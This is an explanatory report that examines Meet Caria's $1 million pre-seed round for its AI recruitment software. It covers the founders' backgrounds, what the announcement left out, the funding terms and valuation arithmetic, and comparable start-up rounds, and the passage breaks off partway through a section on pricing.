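# Meet Caria's $1 million pre-seed round for AI recruitment software

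## What did Meet Caria announce in January 2026?

Meet Caria is a small US company that develops AI recruitment software. On 13 January 2026 it announced that it had raised $1 million at a $3 million valuation. It described the deal as a pre-seed round, which is a start-up's earliest outside funding, and named the lead investor as ANF Investment, a Dubai firm whose chief executive is Ali Al Shamsi.

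Meet Caria (2026) published the news in a press release of seven short paragraphs on GlobeNewswire, which distributes companies' own announcements. The company planned to spend the money on further developing its software, Caria, which supports "job creation, candidate sourcing, interviewing, and candidate evaluation". Caria was still in beta, with outside users trying a test version before general release. The company said its clients were in the United States, Europe and the Middle East, and named PayPal, the telecoms operator du and the consultancy Capgemini among the beta users. Much of the rest of the release describes the careers of the three co-founders and the chief technology officer. The release contains no quotations from the founders, Al Shamsi, the firms testing the software or anyone else.

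### Pre-seed, valuation and lead investor

Start-ups usually raise money in rounds. In each round, several investors, or sometimes just one, put in money on the same or similar terms within a set period. A glossary by staff at the US securities regulator, the SEC (2024), starts the sequence with a seed round, followed by Series A, Series B and so on, and has no entry for "pre-seed". According to *Pre-seed funding* (2026), a guide from Carta, which sells software for keeping ownership records, that label spread over the last decade as seed rounds grew larger and founders needed a name for earlier funding.

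Carta acknowledges that there is little agreement on what counts as a pre-seed round. It says that companies usually raise pre-seed money before they have a finished product or any revenue, that most rounds fall between $150,000 and $1 million, and that founders should aim for enough to last 12 to 24 months. Meet Caria's $1 million is at the top of that range. But HiringCafe, a job-search company, used the same label in September 2026 for a $6.8 million round, while reporting 2 million monthly active users. The term therefore indicates little more than that Meet Caria considers itself to be at an early stage.

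A valuation is what a company is worth according to an analyst or, in a funding round, according to the company and its investors. The agreed figure determines how much of the company an investor gets for a given sum. A young private company has no stock market price, so the two sides negotiate the figure, and they may have little or no revenue to base it on.

According to an Open University course page, *6.2 The Role of the Lead Investor*, the lead investor typically commits the largest portion of the money, sets the initial terms and coordinates the other investors. That page describes Series A rounds, which come later than pre-seed. Decile Hub's *What is a Lead* (2023) adds due diligence, or checking the company before investing, to the lead's job and says a minor investor may sometimes take the lead. A fundraising coach writing on Product Hunt, a site where start-ups present new products,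 notes that the term has no strict legal definition. ANF could therefore have led the round whether it supplied the whole $1 million or only a modest part of it.

### What the software is for

Large employers generally manage their hiring with an applicant tracking system (ATS). TechTarget's *What is an applicant tracking system (ATS)?* defines it as software that manages job postings and applications, makes information about job seekers searchable and tracks each candidate through the hiring process. An ATS also helps schedule interviews and sends automatic emails. Many recommend the top applicants, based on keywords or deeper AI analysis.

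Meet Caria presents Caria as something that works with an employer's existing ATS. In the press release it described hiring as work that companies often spread over internal tools, outside service providers and manual steps, and it offered to bring that work together in one place. The four activities it listed follow the usual order of a hire:

- Job creation is the writing and posting of the vacancy.
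- Sourcing means finding and approaching people who may suit the job, including people who have not applied.
- In the interview, the employer (or in this case the software) puts questions to the candidate.
- Evaluation is the judging and comparing of candidates, from which a shortlist or an offer follows.

None of these uses of AI is unusual. The UK government's guidance *Responsible AI in Recruitment* divides recruitment into sourcing, screening, interview and selection, and reports that organisations use AI at every stage. When the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, audited companies that make AI recruitment tools, it found products for sourcing, screening and selection, including some that suggest potential candidates. Meet Caria proposes to cover most of these stages with one product. Its help pages, which spell the company's name MeetCaria, describe three tools in one platform: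 aFinder searches candidate profiles, aHunter sends outreach messages and aRecruiter conducts video interviews.

In the press release, Meet Caria also calls itself an "AI-native" company without explaining the term, and describes its software as "AI-based". BriefGlance's *Meet Caria's AI Platform Raises $1M to Revolutionize Enterprise Hiring* (2026), which rewrites the announcement with much added commentary, gives the fullest explanation. In that article, "AI-native" means that the developers built the product around AI from the start, whereas makers of older tracking systems added AI features to existing software. BriefGlance also credits the design with "autonomous decision-making" and "continuous learning", neither of which Meet Caria claimed in its release.

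The distinction makes sense, but nobody enforces it. In October 2026 Jooba, a San Francisco business that had raised $4 million, introduced itself as an "AI-native recruiting firm". It sells a mix of human expertise and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks of several steps with little supervision). If the same term fits both a software supplier and a recruiting firm that relies partly on people, a buyer cannot tell from it how much of the work the software does or who makes the decisions. Meet Caria also did not say in its announcement which AI models Caria runs on, or whether it had trained any of its own.

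### What Meet Caria left out

Meet Caria did not say whether the $3 million valuation was pre-money (the agreed value before the new investment) or post-money (the value including that investment), which is the most consequential gap in the announcement. According to the SEC glossary, the same figure describes a more valuable company if it is pre-money, and the difference can considerably change how much of the company the investors end up owning.

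The company did not name the legal instrument either. ANF may have bought a share of the business outright. The announcement calls the company Meet Caria LLC, a limited liability company, so that share would be a membership interest, not stock. ANF may instead have made a loan that converts into ownership later, called a convertible note. Or it may have signed a simple agreement for future equity (SAFE), under which an investor pays now and receives ownership only when a later event occurs, such as another funding round or a sale of the company.

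A SAFE is the best guess, because Carta reports that SAFEs made up 93% of pre-seed rounds in the second quarter of 2026. But the SAFE Carta describes promises preferred stock, which corporations issue, so an LLC would probably need to adapt the contract or change its legal form.

SAFEs generally don't set a valuation at signing. Many contain a valuation cap, the highest company value at which the investor's money will convert into ownership, and Carta warns founders that a cap is not a valuation. If Meet Caria did use a SAFE, its "$3 million valuation" could be a cap, and ANF might not own any of the company yet. This is conjecture, but it is consistent with the announcement's wording.

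Meet Caria said that ANF led the round, which suggests that other investors took part, but it named none and gave no breakdown of the $1 million. Investment databases list only ANF. This is weak evidence that ANF was the sole investor, because a database that relies on the announcement could hardly list investors the announcement doesn't name.

Meet Caria's announcement did not include its revenue, number of paying customers, or headcount. The company mentioned "enterprise beta users" and "clients" across three regions, but neither term shows whether anyone pays. A beta user may be a large company with a contract, or a few of its recruiters trying a free account. The only headcount figure comes from the software directory Toolradar, where the profile *Meet Caria* lists six employees without giving a source and is marked "unclaimed".

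Other young companies in the field have said more about their backers. When Dex, an AI recruiting start-up, announced a $5.3 million seed round in April 2026, Fortune (2026) spoke to its founder, Paddy Lambros, and named several investors besides the lead, as well as the $8.4 million Dex had raised in total. HiringCafe also named two investment firms besides its lead investor. Meet Caria could easily have published a similar list, which would have shown whether anyone besides ANF had invested.

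### How the news spread

Much of the online coverage of the deal appears to come from the company's press release. HRTech Cube's *Meet Caria Raises $1M Pre-Seed Round at $3M Valuation* reproduces the release word for word, minus the contact details. Raising.fi's *Meet Caria* is a database entry with one round, one date and one investor. VCBacked's *Meet Caria* (2026) has the same facts, describes the company as "a leading international business in technology, consulting, business", and supplies ready-made citations to its page. VCBacked lists the company's headquarters as Newark, while other databases list New York. The difference seems to stem from the release, which has a New York dateline and a postal address in Newark, Delaware.

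Some pages add details that are not in the release, and these need more care because they look like the product of research. BriefGlance has an "Expert Consensus" box in which unnamed experts regard the platform as "a promising disruptor", and the same article ends with an appeal for relevant experts to contribute their opinions. BriefGlance also put the market for AI recruitment software at $1.78 billion in 2024, rising to $7 billion by 2033, and named HireVue, Eightfold AI and Greenhouse as competitors. Even if correct, these details are about the industry rather than Meet Caria.

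BriefGlance wrote that the round was "bringing the startup's valuation to $3 million", and Preqin's *Meet Caria*, an entry in a database for professional investors, states that the company "currently has" a valuation of that size. Both phrasings suggest a post-money figure, but neither source gives evidence beyond the number in the press release. They therefore don't settle whether the valuation is pre-money or post-money, which Meet Caria left open.

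Preqin's profile of Meet Caria includes details that are not in the announcement. It gives 2023 as the founding year, mentions plans to enter South America and Southeast Asia by the end of 2026, and lists subscription plans at $990 and $1,290 a month, though listed prices do not prove that the company has paying customers. The details are specific enough to suggest a source, perhaps the company or its website, but the profile does not cite one.

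Two more databases mixed the funding news with older advertising. Founder Lodge's *MeetCaria* (2026) dates the round to 15 January, two days late, and includes promotional text for "Meet AI", an earlier name for the founders' recruitment product. According to that text, the product automates up to 90% of hiring, draws on more than 950 million LinkedIn profiles and can interview 300,000 candidates in under an hour. SignalBase's *MeetCaria Raises $1.0*, on a site that sells leads to sales teams, reads like a news story but names no investor. It gives the same 90% and 950 million figures, but changes the 300,000 interviews to "hundreds of thousands of candidates in a short timeframe". The claims match so closely that both pages almost certainly draw on the company's own marketing copy, which SignalBase presents as reported fact.

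Reviews don't provide good independent evidence either. Toolradar says it tested both Meet Caria and JobAdder, an established recruitment product, and makes Meet Caria its "overall pick" for work with AI agents. However, the method note on the same comparison page lists zero verified reviews. Toolradar's profile of Meet Caria also lists different beta partners from the press release, adding Coinbase and DHL and omitting du.

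No outlet in English or French seems to have done its own reporting on the round. A reporter could have asked ANF how much it invested and on what terms, or asked PayPal, du and Capgemini what their staff did with the software. Fortune at least interviewed the founder of Dex, but there is no such interview for Meet Caria, and the company is the only source for the many pages about its funding.

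## Who is behind the company, and what did it claim before?

Meet Caria has three co-founders, Darrell Mbow, Mat Fuller and Ishaq Cisse, and a chief technology officer, Swatantra Kumar. Mbow and Cisse previously ran a recruitment firm in Paris, Fuller makes visual effects, and Kumar helped start an Indian company that trained graduates for their first jobs. In 2023 the three co-founders were already promoting an AI recruitment product called Meet AI, which had supposedly raised more than $5 million, a claim that is hard to reconcile with a $1 million pre-seed round in 2026.

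### The founders and the technical chief

In its announcement, Meet Caria described Mbow as an entrepreneur with experience in recruitment and enterprise consulting. It introduced Cisse as the former co-founder and marketing chief of "Molitor International Consulting", with earlier jobs at the hotel group Accor and at Uber. Most of the evidence for both careers comes from the men's own businesses. A press release from Molitor International Conseil (2022) lists Mbow as chief executive and Cisse as the contact person, which at least shows they were working together by then.

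Haute Living's *It's Time To Meet AI* (2023), a magazine article about Mbow, says that Cisse had been marketing director of Uber Portugal and that Mbow had led campaigns for Vogue, GQ and Rolls-Royce through a business called Reprezent Agency. But the byline is "Haute Partners" and the last line is "Written in partnership with Tedfuel", so the article is probably closer to advertising than to reporting. It cites no source for either man's career.

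Fuller's record has better support. SHOOTonline, a trade publication, covered his move to Seed, a Chicago company that represents directors. *Director Mat Fuller Joins Seed's Roster* (2020) describes him as an Emmy-nominated visual effects artist who founded his own company, Dark Matter FX, in 2015. It lists commercials for Jaguar and Pixar and concert visuals for Chris Brown among his credits. These details match Meet Caria's account, but the article does not mention Coca-Cola, the other brand in Meet Caria's description of him.

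Dark Matter FX's website also lists Fuller as its chief executive and as Chris Brown's current tour visual creative director. If that page is up to date, he is running another business alongside Meet Caria. His experience could help with the look of an on-screen interviewer, but neither source mentions any work in recruitment before Meet AI.

Of the four, Kumar has the confirmed experience most relevant to building hiring software. He launched Able Jobs with two others in May 2019, according to KrASIA's news profile *Able Jobs makes entry-level hiring easier for companies in India*. The company trained new graduates for entry-level sales and customer support jobs. Y Combinator, a US investor that funds start-ups in batches, lists him (as "Svatantra Kumar") among the former founders of Able, which was in its Winter 2020 batch. The staffing start-up Instawork later bought the company, according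 to an August 2024 headline on the same page.

In *Swatantra Kumar*, his profile on the mentoring site GrowthMentor, Kumar says that he was Able's chief technology officer, that its app passed 2.5 million installs, and that it placed more than 25,000 students in jobs. He says he stepped down in 2023, took a break, and was then "building again". The profile does not mention Meet Caria. His profile on the recruitment site Weekday, also titled *Swatantra Kumar*, adds that he worked earlier as a data science engineer at Yatra and founded a note-sharing platform for students.

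Both profiles put Kumar on the Forbes 30 Under 30 list for Asia, but Meet Caria called him a 30 Under 30 honoree "in India". Forbes India has its own list, so the company may have named the wrong one. How much time he gives Meet Caria matters more. The announcement describes him as both its technical chief and the founder of another company, WhatBytes, without explaining what WhatBytes does or whether its staff work on Caria.

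### Molitor and the Forbes ranking

Molitor International Conseil specialised in recruitment process outsourcing (RPO), in which an employer hands some or all of its hiring to an outside firm. The company said it started in Paris in 2018 and combined experienced headhunters with artificial intelligence. In September 2022 it announced it would open a New York office in January 2023 under the name Molitor International Partners. It said it had completed more than 1,460 recruitments and that its project management system could save clients 40 to 50% of their recruitment costs, but it published no client data to support the savings figure.

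It is unclear whether the New York office opened as planned. TapTalent's directory entry, *Molitor International Conseil*, lists 15 staff, a French telephone number and a New York address different from the one in the 2022 release. It also says that the firm began in New York, which contradicts Molitor's own history. None of this is strong evidence, though the French number would fit with most of the work having stayed in Paris.

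Meet Caria's announcement introduces Mbow without naming Molitor, his "previous company", which it says was "ranked among France's Top 100 companies by Forbes". Molitor had already made this claim in the 2022 release, where it also called itself a "top-ranking French recruitment company by Forbes". The two claims are different, since a firm could lead a list of recruiters without being among the top 100 companies in the country.

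Haute Living published a third version in 2023, in which Forbes recognised Molitor as one of the top 100 companies "representing French excellence". The article includes a photograph of Cisse and Mbow captioned "for Forbes Magazine © 2019", so the two men may well have appeared in Forbes in some form about a year after starting the firm. But no Forbes list naming Molitor seems to be online, and none of the three accounts gives the title or date of one.

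The "French excellence" wording is probably closest to what Forbes published. A one-year-old recruitment firm could not plausibly be among the 100 largest companies in France, but it could be in a themed selection of promising businesses. If so, the 2026 announcement makes the honour sound considerably bigger than it was. The claim needs a link to the original list before it is given weight. Mbow's 2022 statement that the French business magazine Challenges had cited Molitor as the recruitment model of the future likewise needs a link to the original article.

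### From Meet AI to Meet Caria

By July 2023, Mbow, Cisse and Fuller were promoting Meet AI, also written Meet.AI. Haute Living described a product that would take a job description, look for suitable people, and approach them "as if it were a human recruiter". Animated AI avatars would then interview the candidates on screen in real time. The software would also send candidates feedback and sync calendars. Haute Living gave a launch date of October or November 2023, said more than 1,500 companies were waiting for early access, and invited readers to join the waiting list at m-e-e-t.ai.

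Caria is recognisably the same idea. MeetCaria's *Quick Start*, a help page apparently last updated in late 2025, tells new customers to sign up at m-e-e-t.ai and choose an AI avatar for their interviews. Its author is "Ishaq from MeetCaria", presumably Cisse. Another help page answers "What's MeetCaria?" with a sentence that begins "MeetAI is an AI Hiring Engine". The Founder Lodge entry for the 2026 round has a demo booking link under the name "timetomeetai", which is almost the headline of the 2023 article.

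In 2023 Meet AI was going to deliver candidates into its own applicant tracking system, while Caria is supposed to work with the system an employer already has. That is easier to sell to large companies, which are unlikely to replace their hiring databases for a start-up. The list of languages also grew. Haute Living listed seven, including "Indian", which is not a language, and said five more were promised, while the company now claims 27 on its help pages.

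It is not clear who built the 2023 product or whether it launched on time. Kumar does not appear in the Haute Living article, and he left Able only that year. Preqin's unsourced profile gives 2023 as the founding year, which would fit a simple change of name. The shared people, web address and interview format show that Meet Caria continued the Meet AI project, but not that one legal company owned it throughout, which matters for the funding.

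### The $5 million claim

The Haute Living article's headline says that Mbow "Raises $5M To Redefine The Way We Hire", and its text says that Meet.AI had "successfully raised over $5 million in funding" before its launch. The article names no investor and gives no date or terms for the funding. The magazine states the figure in its own words rather than quoting Mbow, so he may not have supplied it, although the article describes a conversation with him.

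Two and a half years later, the same three founders announced a round a fifth of that size and called it pre-seed. If one company had received more than $5 million by July 2023 and then agreed a $3 million valuation in January 2026, its investors had put in more than the company was now worth. That does happen, usually when a start-up has spent its money and has little to show for it. But a company in that position would not normally call its next round pre-seed, and Meet Caria mentioned no earlier funding.

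The investors may have promised the money but never paid it. Founders sometimes count commitments as money raised, and an investor can make payment depend on a milestone such as a product launch. Meet AI may have missed its launch date, or the investors may have changed their minds.

A different legal entity could also have received the earlier funding, in which case Meet Caria LLC could truthfully call its 2026 round its first. Haute Living did not say which company was behind Meet AI, and Mbow and Cisse already had Molitor in France and plans for a related business in New York. Preqin's founding date of 2023 counts only slightly against this explanation, because a database may date a company from the start of the project rather than from its registration.

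The claim may also have been wrong, perhaps because somebody exaggerated or mistook a fundraising target or a valuation for money already raised. Such an error is more likely to go unchecked in an article written with a promotional partner.

None of these explanations is established. Preqin records only one deal for the company, and Toolradar lists one round totaling $1 million, but both entries follow the 2026 announcement so closely that the absence of any 2023 funding means little. Until the founders clarify this, there is no good reason to add the $5 million to Meet Caria's funding, and there isn't enough evidence to accuse anyone of inventing it.

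### ANF Investment and the missing paperwork

The 2026 round at least has a named investor, ANF Investment, but almost everything we can report about the firm comes from Meet Caria's announcement. A simple web search brings up no page about the firm or about Ali Al Shamsi as its head. Preqin lists ANF as a "new investor" in Meet Caria, but the listing doesn't give its size, owners or other investments.

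This is less suspicious than it may sound, because wealthy individuals and families often invest through private firms that don't look for outside clients and so don't much need a website. But when a well-known fund leads a round, outsiders can guess from its past investments how carefully it checks companies. They can't do that with ANF, so its decision to invest is weak evidence about Caria's quality.

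A US securities filing might clarify the company's funding. Companies that sell ownership to private investors in the United States usually rely on an exemption called Regulation D, which lets them avoid the full registration required for a public offering. They must file a notice called Form D with the SEC within 15 days of the first sale. The form lists the company's executives and directors, the kind of security it is selling, how much it hopes to raise, how much it has sold so far and how many investors have bought. A Form D for the 2026 round could therefore show whether ANF invested alone and how much of the $1 million had arrived. One from 2023 could do the same for the $5 million.

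However, the absence of a Form D would prove very little, because a company that relies only on Regulation S, which covers sales made outside the United States, does not have to file one. A sale to a Dubai firm could easily qualify, as could a sale to French investors in 2023. If the company that sold the shares was French and had no US buyers, there would be even less reason to expect an American filing.

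Companies can also sell securities to a few investors under a more general exemption for private sales, which doesn't require a Form D. Some start-ups that should file don't, because they don't lose the Regulation D exemption just by missing the filing. Anyone searching the SEC's database would also need the company's legal name, and Meet AI's is unknown. A filing would be good evidence that a sale took place, but the lack of one is little evidence that the investment was invented.

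### What the beta users show

The most impressive claim in the announcement is that PayPal, du and Capgemini helped develop and test the product by giving feedback on how large companies hire and what they need. Only Meet Caria has made this claim. A statement from one of the three firms would be convincing confirmation, as would an account from a named recruiter there who could describe which jobs the team filled with Caria and how long it used the software.

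The Toolradar profile gives a different list of beta partners from the announcement and makes a more modest claim, referring only to "teams" at those companies. A few recruiters in a group as large as Capgemini can try a tool without the head office choosing it or even knowing about it. The two lists may date from different months, since beta testers come and go, but the difference makes it harder to know who was using the product when the round closed.

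It is easy to become a user. According to MeetCaria, a customer can set up a first hire in under three minutes, and each new account comes with 75 free "coins", the credits that pay for searches and interviews. The free plan covers five searches, one job and one interview, so an employee could use Caria for an afternoon at no cost. But the same page already listed monthly subscriptions before the round, so some beta testers may have been paying customers.

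Large companies usually make a supplier pass security and legal checks before it can handle applicants' data. If PayPal or Capgemini had put Caria through these checks and then used it for real vacancies, that would be a serious endorsement. The announcement mentions feedback on "operational requirements", which suggests more than a casual trial with at least one of the firms, but it doesn't show that any of them hired anyone through Caria.

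### Since the round

Meet Caria has left few public traces since January 2026. In April it had a profile on the software review site G2, which G2's *Meet Caria Reviews & Product Details* describes as managed by the company. The profile shows a demonstration in which the recruiter types or speaks a request and Caria finds candidates, messages them and schedules interviews. Recruiters can also switch a vacancy between AI and human-led hiring. The profile had no customer reviews, while HireVue, an established maker of interview software, had 254 on the same site. Zero is low for a product with clients on three continents, even a young one.

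The software was apparently still on sale in autumn 2026. Toolradar checked the prices on 28 September and found the same Pro and Growth plans that Preqin lists, each $100 a month more than on the older help page. The $390 Starter plan was gone, and Toolradar listed over 30 interview languages, up from 27. The offer therefore changed after the help page was last updated, though this could have been before or after the funding round.

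Besides the expansion into South America and Southeast Asia, Preqin mentioned new features that Meet Caria planned to launch by the middle of 2026. By early December there seemed to be no report of either. The features are almost impossible to check because Preqin did not say what they were. The expansion could go unnoticed because Meet AI was already advertising Spanish and Portuguese in 2023, and a company that sells software online can enter a new market by signing up one customer there. A local office, a named client or a regional partner would be better evidence of expansion, but Meet Caria does not appear to have announced any.

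## What do $1 million and a $3 million valuation mean?

Meet Caria's investors paid $1 million for a third of the company if the $3 million valuation includes their money, or a quarter if it doesn't. Either stake is large for a pre-seed round, since a typical US start-up raising about this much gives up roughly a tenth. The $3 million is a price for the whole company, of which Meet Caria received at most $1 million in cash. That could last from less than a year to nearly three years, depending on costs the company hasn't published.

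### A third or a quarter

A company's post-money valuation is its pre-money valuation plus the new investment. In an example from Y Combinator's *Quick Start Guide* for users of its SAFE contract, a company that raises $2 million at $10 million pre-money is worth $12 million post-money. The new investors' share is their investment divided by the post-money valuation.

If Meet Caria's $3 million valuation is post-money, the company was worth $2 million before the investment and the investors' share is $1 million ÷ $3 million, or 33.3%. If the valuation is pre-money, the company is worth $4 million after the investment and their share is 25%. If Meet Caria then sold for $12 million with no further rounds in between, the investors would receive $4 million with a one-third share or $3 million with a quarter.

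These percentages cover everyone who invested in the round. ANF's own share depends on how much of the $1 million it supplied, which Meet Caria did not disclose. If ANF put in $600,000, it would own 20% of the company if the $3 million valuation is post-money, or 15% if it is pre-money.

The existing owners, who presumably include the three co-founders and perhaps Kumar, keep the other 66.7% or 75%. They could also include earlier investors, if Meet AI really raised the supposed $5 million by 2023 and the money went into the same company.

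A later round would shrink everyone's percentage. Suppose Meet Caria next sells 20% of itself to new investors. Each earlier owner then keeps 80% of the percentage they had before:

| | If $3 million is post-money | If $3 million is pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the investment | $2 million | $3 million |
| Value after the investment | $3 million | $4 million |
| Investors in the 2026 round | 33.3% | 25% |
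| Existing owners | 66.7% | 75% |
| Investors in the 2026 round, after a later 20% sale | 26.7% | 20% |
| Existing owners, after a later 20% sale | 53.3% | 60% |

Dilution reduces the owners' percentage but not necessarily the value of their holding. After the 2026 round, their 66.7% was worth $2 million. If the new investors paid $2 million for their 20%, the company would be worth $10 million, and the original owners' remaining 53.3% would be worth $5.3 million on paper.

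The table leaves out any shares set aside for employees. Y Combinator's example of a later round reserves 10% for future staff. With the same reserve, Meet Caria's existing owners would keep 52.5% of the company after one more round if the $3 million valuation is pre-money. If it is post-money, they would keep 46.7% and lose their majority.

### What the investors may have signed

The table assumes that the investors already own their share, which is only true of a priced round. In a priced round, investors buy stock or membership units at a stated price, which sets the company's valuation, according to Haynes Boone's *SAFEs and Convertible Notes* (2021). Priced rounds often also give investors board seats, vetoes or information rights. Meet Caria did not announce any such rights for ANF.

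A convertible note is a loan, so it normally earns interest and has a maturity date, when the company must repay the money or convert it into ownership. A SAFE has neither, and after the investor sends the money, nothing more happens until the company raises a priced round, is sold or closes.

If the company is sold before the SAFE converts, the investor receives the larger of the original investment and the value of the stake it would have had. Suppose the 2026 investors hold SAFEs with a $3 million post-money cap. In a $9 million sale, they would receive about $3 million. In a $1.5 million sale, they would get their $1 million back, leaving $500,000 for everyone else, assuming the company had no debts. If Meet Caria closed down, they would be repaid only after its creditors, so they might well get nothing.

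A SAFE also protects investors if the next round values the company below the cap, because it then converts at that lower valuation. Carta's *In the pre-seed market, valuation caps on new SAFEs keep getting bigger* (2026) gives the example of a fund that invests $1 million with a $10 million cap. The fund gets 10% if the next round values the company at $100 million, but 20% if the valuation is only $5 million. By the same simplified arithmetic, Meet Caria's investors would get a third of the company at any later valuation above $3 million, and half at $2 million. The new investment would then dilute all existing stakes, including theirs.

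All of this applies to post-money SAFEs. With older, pre-money SAFEs, the investor can't know the final percentage at signing, because SAFEs that the company signs later can dilute it. Carta found that 91% of the SAFEs on its platform in the second quarter of 2026 were post-money. So if Meet Caria used an ordinary US SAFE, a third is the more likely share. But Meet Caria is an LLC with a lead investor in Dubai, so it may not have used one.

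### Why the LLC matters

An LLC can't use the standard SAFE unmodified, because it has no stock to promise. In Y Combinator's template, *Postmoney Safe with Valuation Cap*, both parties also confirm that they have changed only the blanks and bracketed terms, so a version rewritten for an LLC would no longer be the standard document. Rewriting it would also take custom legal work, which people largely use SAFEs to avoid.

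Convertible notes have a different problem, which the law firm Mintz described in *LLCs and Convertible Debt* (2019). US tax law generally treats an LLC as a partnership, so its profits and losses go on the owners' tax returns. Each owner has a "basis", which is roughly what they have put in, plus profits and a share of the company's debt, minus losses and payouts. If the company pays an owner more than their basis, the excess is usually taxable.

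Suppose Meet Caria borrowed the $1 million on a convertible note and the founders had put in no money. The debt would raise their combined tax basis to $1 million. As the company spent the money, its losses would reduce that basis to zero, and the founders could deduct those losses from other income. When the note converted, tax law would treat the debt as repaid and the founders as having received $1 million in cash. They could owe tax on a gain of up to $1 million despite receiving no cash. An LLC can avoid this by choosing to be taxed as a corporation, but no public information shows whether Meet Caria did.

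Many later investors require an LLC to become a corporation before they invest. According to Mintz, the conversion is tax-free only if the LLC's owners and the new investors together hold more than 80% of the new corporation's voting stock, and holders of convertible notes may not count towards that total. If the 2026 investors held notes worth a third of Meet Caria, the founders and the new investors in the example above would together hold only 73.3%. Good advisers can often structure the conversion to avoid the tax, but they charge for that work.

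Mintz suggests that many LLCs would do better to sell ownership directly at the seed stage, which makes it more plausible that ANF bought membership units. SAFEs dominate Carta's pre-seed data, but Carta's customers are mostly venture-backed companies, which are usually corporations, so the data may be a poor guide to an LLC. A SAFE is still possible, but less likely than Carta's data alone would suggest.

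### A low price for a US start-up

A $3 million valuation is low by the standards of US pre-seed rounds. *State of Pre-Seed 2025 in review* (Shad, 2026) put the median cap on post-money SAFEs at about $10 million for rounds of $250,000 to $1 million, and at $15 million for rounds of $1 million to $2.5 million. Meet Caria's round is on the border between the two groups. At those caps, $1 million would have bought 10% or 6.7% of the company.

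Other Carta figures are also well above Meet Caria's $3 million valuation. In *Defining Pre-Seed With Real Quantitative Criteria*, Walker (2026) found that many caps clustered around $10 million to $11 million among start-ups that had raised between $800,000 and $2 million. AI companies typically got caps 15 to 20% higher than others. Y Combinator's *The SAFE* illustrates its contract with a founder who sells 15% for $1 million, a much smaller stake than Meet Caria's owners gave up, which implies a cap of about $6.7 million.

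These caps slightly overstate what the companies were worth, because investors and founders usually set a cap a little above their estimate of a company's current value. But Carta calls the usual premium "relatively small", and it could hardly explain the gap between $3 million and $10 million.

The price may reflect the founders' bargaining position more than their software. In *Pre-Seed Fundraising Is Not Fair and Data Proves It*, Walker (2026) discussed hundreds of start-ups that had each raised about $1 million on SAFEs, some with caps of $5 million and others $30 million. He thinks caps mostly reflect how excited particular investors are about the founders. People leaving AI research labs can get a high cap with no real product, while less sought-after founders need revenue or a working product to raise anything. Meet Caria's founders had a working test version but no background in AI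 research, so a low price roughly fits Walker's account.

The amount raised was unremarkable but not small. In the first-quarter edition of Carta's *State of Pre-Seed* (2026), rounds between $1 million and $2.5 million made up 18% of all pre-seed rounds, down from 24% three years earlier, while rounds under $1 million had become more common. The second-quarter edition of Carta's *State of Pre-Seed* (2026) put the average SAFE or note at $276,000, a record. Companies often sign several of these contracts in one round, so the average round is larger, but $1 million from ANF alone would have been an unusually large single pre-seed investment.

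Founders commonly sell more of the company in a later, usually larger seed round. Carta puts the median dilution in seed deals at 19 to 20% for the last quarter of 2025. Meet Caria's owners gave up more than that at pre-seed and will probably have to sell another large share if they raise a seed round.

Figures from Equidam, which sells valuation software, make the deal look less unusual. Its *Startup Valuation Delta* (2026) reports that the median pre-seed valuation worldwide in the first half of 2026 was $5.2 million and the median amount sought was $520,000. US founders planned to give up much more of their companies than most, 26.9% on average, because they wanted to raise $1.9 million on a valuation of $5.16 million. That percentage is consistent with the other two US figures only if the valuation is pre-money, so the comparable figure for Meet Caria is its pre-money value of $2 million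 or $3 million.

By that measure, Meet Caria gave up a fairly normal share for a US company but raised about half as much money at a much lower valuation. In the Middle East, Equidam's averages were a $5.56 million valuation and 10.3% dilution, so the deal doesn't look typical there either. Equidam's figures come from valuations that start-ups completed on its platform, not from closed deals, and many of those founders may never have found an investor at the price they wanted.

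The low valuation makes the announcement slightly more credible, because a company inventing a figure to impress customers would probably have picked a bigger one.

### Other recruitment and Gulf rounds

The closest match among AI recruitment companies is AINA, from Limassol in Cyprus, which announced a $1 million seed round three days after Meet Caria announced its pre-seed round. According to IT Brief's *AINA raises USD $1 million for AI hiring platform rollout* (2026), the money came from one angel investor, a wealthy individual whom AINA did not name. AINA sells AI interviews, as Meet Caria does, and its own applicant tracking system. It said it had conducted more than 2,000 interviews and helped to fill more than 300 jobs.

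AINA reported its figures itself and did not explain how it calculated the savings it claimed for clients. But it gave some measure of how much customers had used its product, whereas Meet Caria named large companies without saying how many interviews they had run. Meet Caria named its lead investor and gave a valuation, which AINA did not. An outsider could not work out from either announcement whether the investors paid a fair price.

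Kahn (2026), in *AI-powered recruiting startup Dex raises $5.3 million seed round*, reported that Dex had raised $3.1 million at pre-seed in 2025, about three times Meet Caria's amount. By its seed round in April 2026, Dex had annualised revenue of about $1.8 million, which is what its recent sales would total over a year. Its founder declined to discuss the valuation.

Dex charges employers 20 to 30% of the salary of each person they hire, as traditional search firms do, instead of selling them software. On a $150,000 salary, the lowest fee would be $30,000, which is almost three years of Caria's $890 monthly plan. Unlike Dex, Meet Caria gets paid for the search and the interview even if nobody gets hired. Their funding is therefore only loosely comparable, even though both companies use AI to interview candidates.

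Another reason HiringCafe's $6.8 million pre-seed round is a poor comparison is that Spark Capital, which led the round, was paying for an existing audience that Meet Caria doesn't have. *HiringCafe lands $6.8M to fix the broken job hunt* (Adebayo, 2026) describes the company as running a job search engine with a free AI agent for job seekers.

Metaview is further along still. It raised $35 million in June 2025, a year after a $7 million Series A, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI hiring startup Metaview raises $35M to automate recruiters’ admin work* (2025). Its main product takes notes in interviews that people conduct, and its clients include Sony and Deliveroo. Like Meet Caria, it was also building tools to write job posts and find candidates. The round is little help in judging what Meet Caria should have been worth, but it was 35 times the size of Meet Caria's and shows how much a competitor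 in the same market can spend.

In the Gulf, $1 million is not unusual for a first round. CapQuest, a Dubai company that makes software for recording company ownership, raised the same amount at pre-seed in October 2026. Wamda's *CapQuest closes $1 million pre-Seed funding to expand globally* (2026) reports that Oraseya Capital and AMKM Family Office led the round and that the company had customers in 11 countries. A month earlier, the Saudi company Gaia, which sells AI search and assistants to large organisations, raised $1.5 million (Wamda, *Saudi AI startup Gaia secures $1.5 million to scale enterprise platform*, 2026).

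Neither company published a valuation, so their investors may have received much less than a quarter. But valuations as low as Meet Caria's do appear in news from the wider region. The Egyptian property start-up Aqar Exit attracted investment at a $2 million valuation in the same month as the CapQuest round, according to a Wamda headline.

### What Caria costs

Meet Caria sells its software by subscription or by use. In Meet Caria's *Understanding Coins & Plans*, an undated help page, one coin costs $0.50. Revealing a candidate's profile takes one coin, an interview takes 24 ($12) and a job takes 80 ($40). Subscribers get a monthly allowance of all three, at a large discount to the price in coins:

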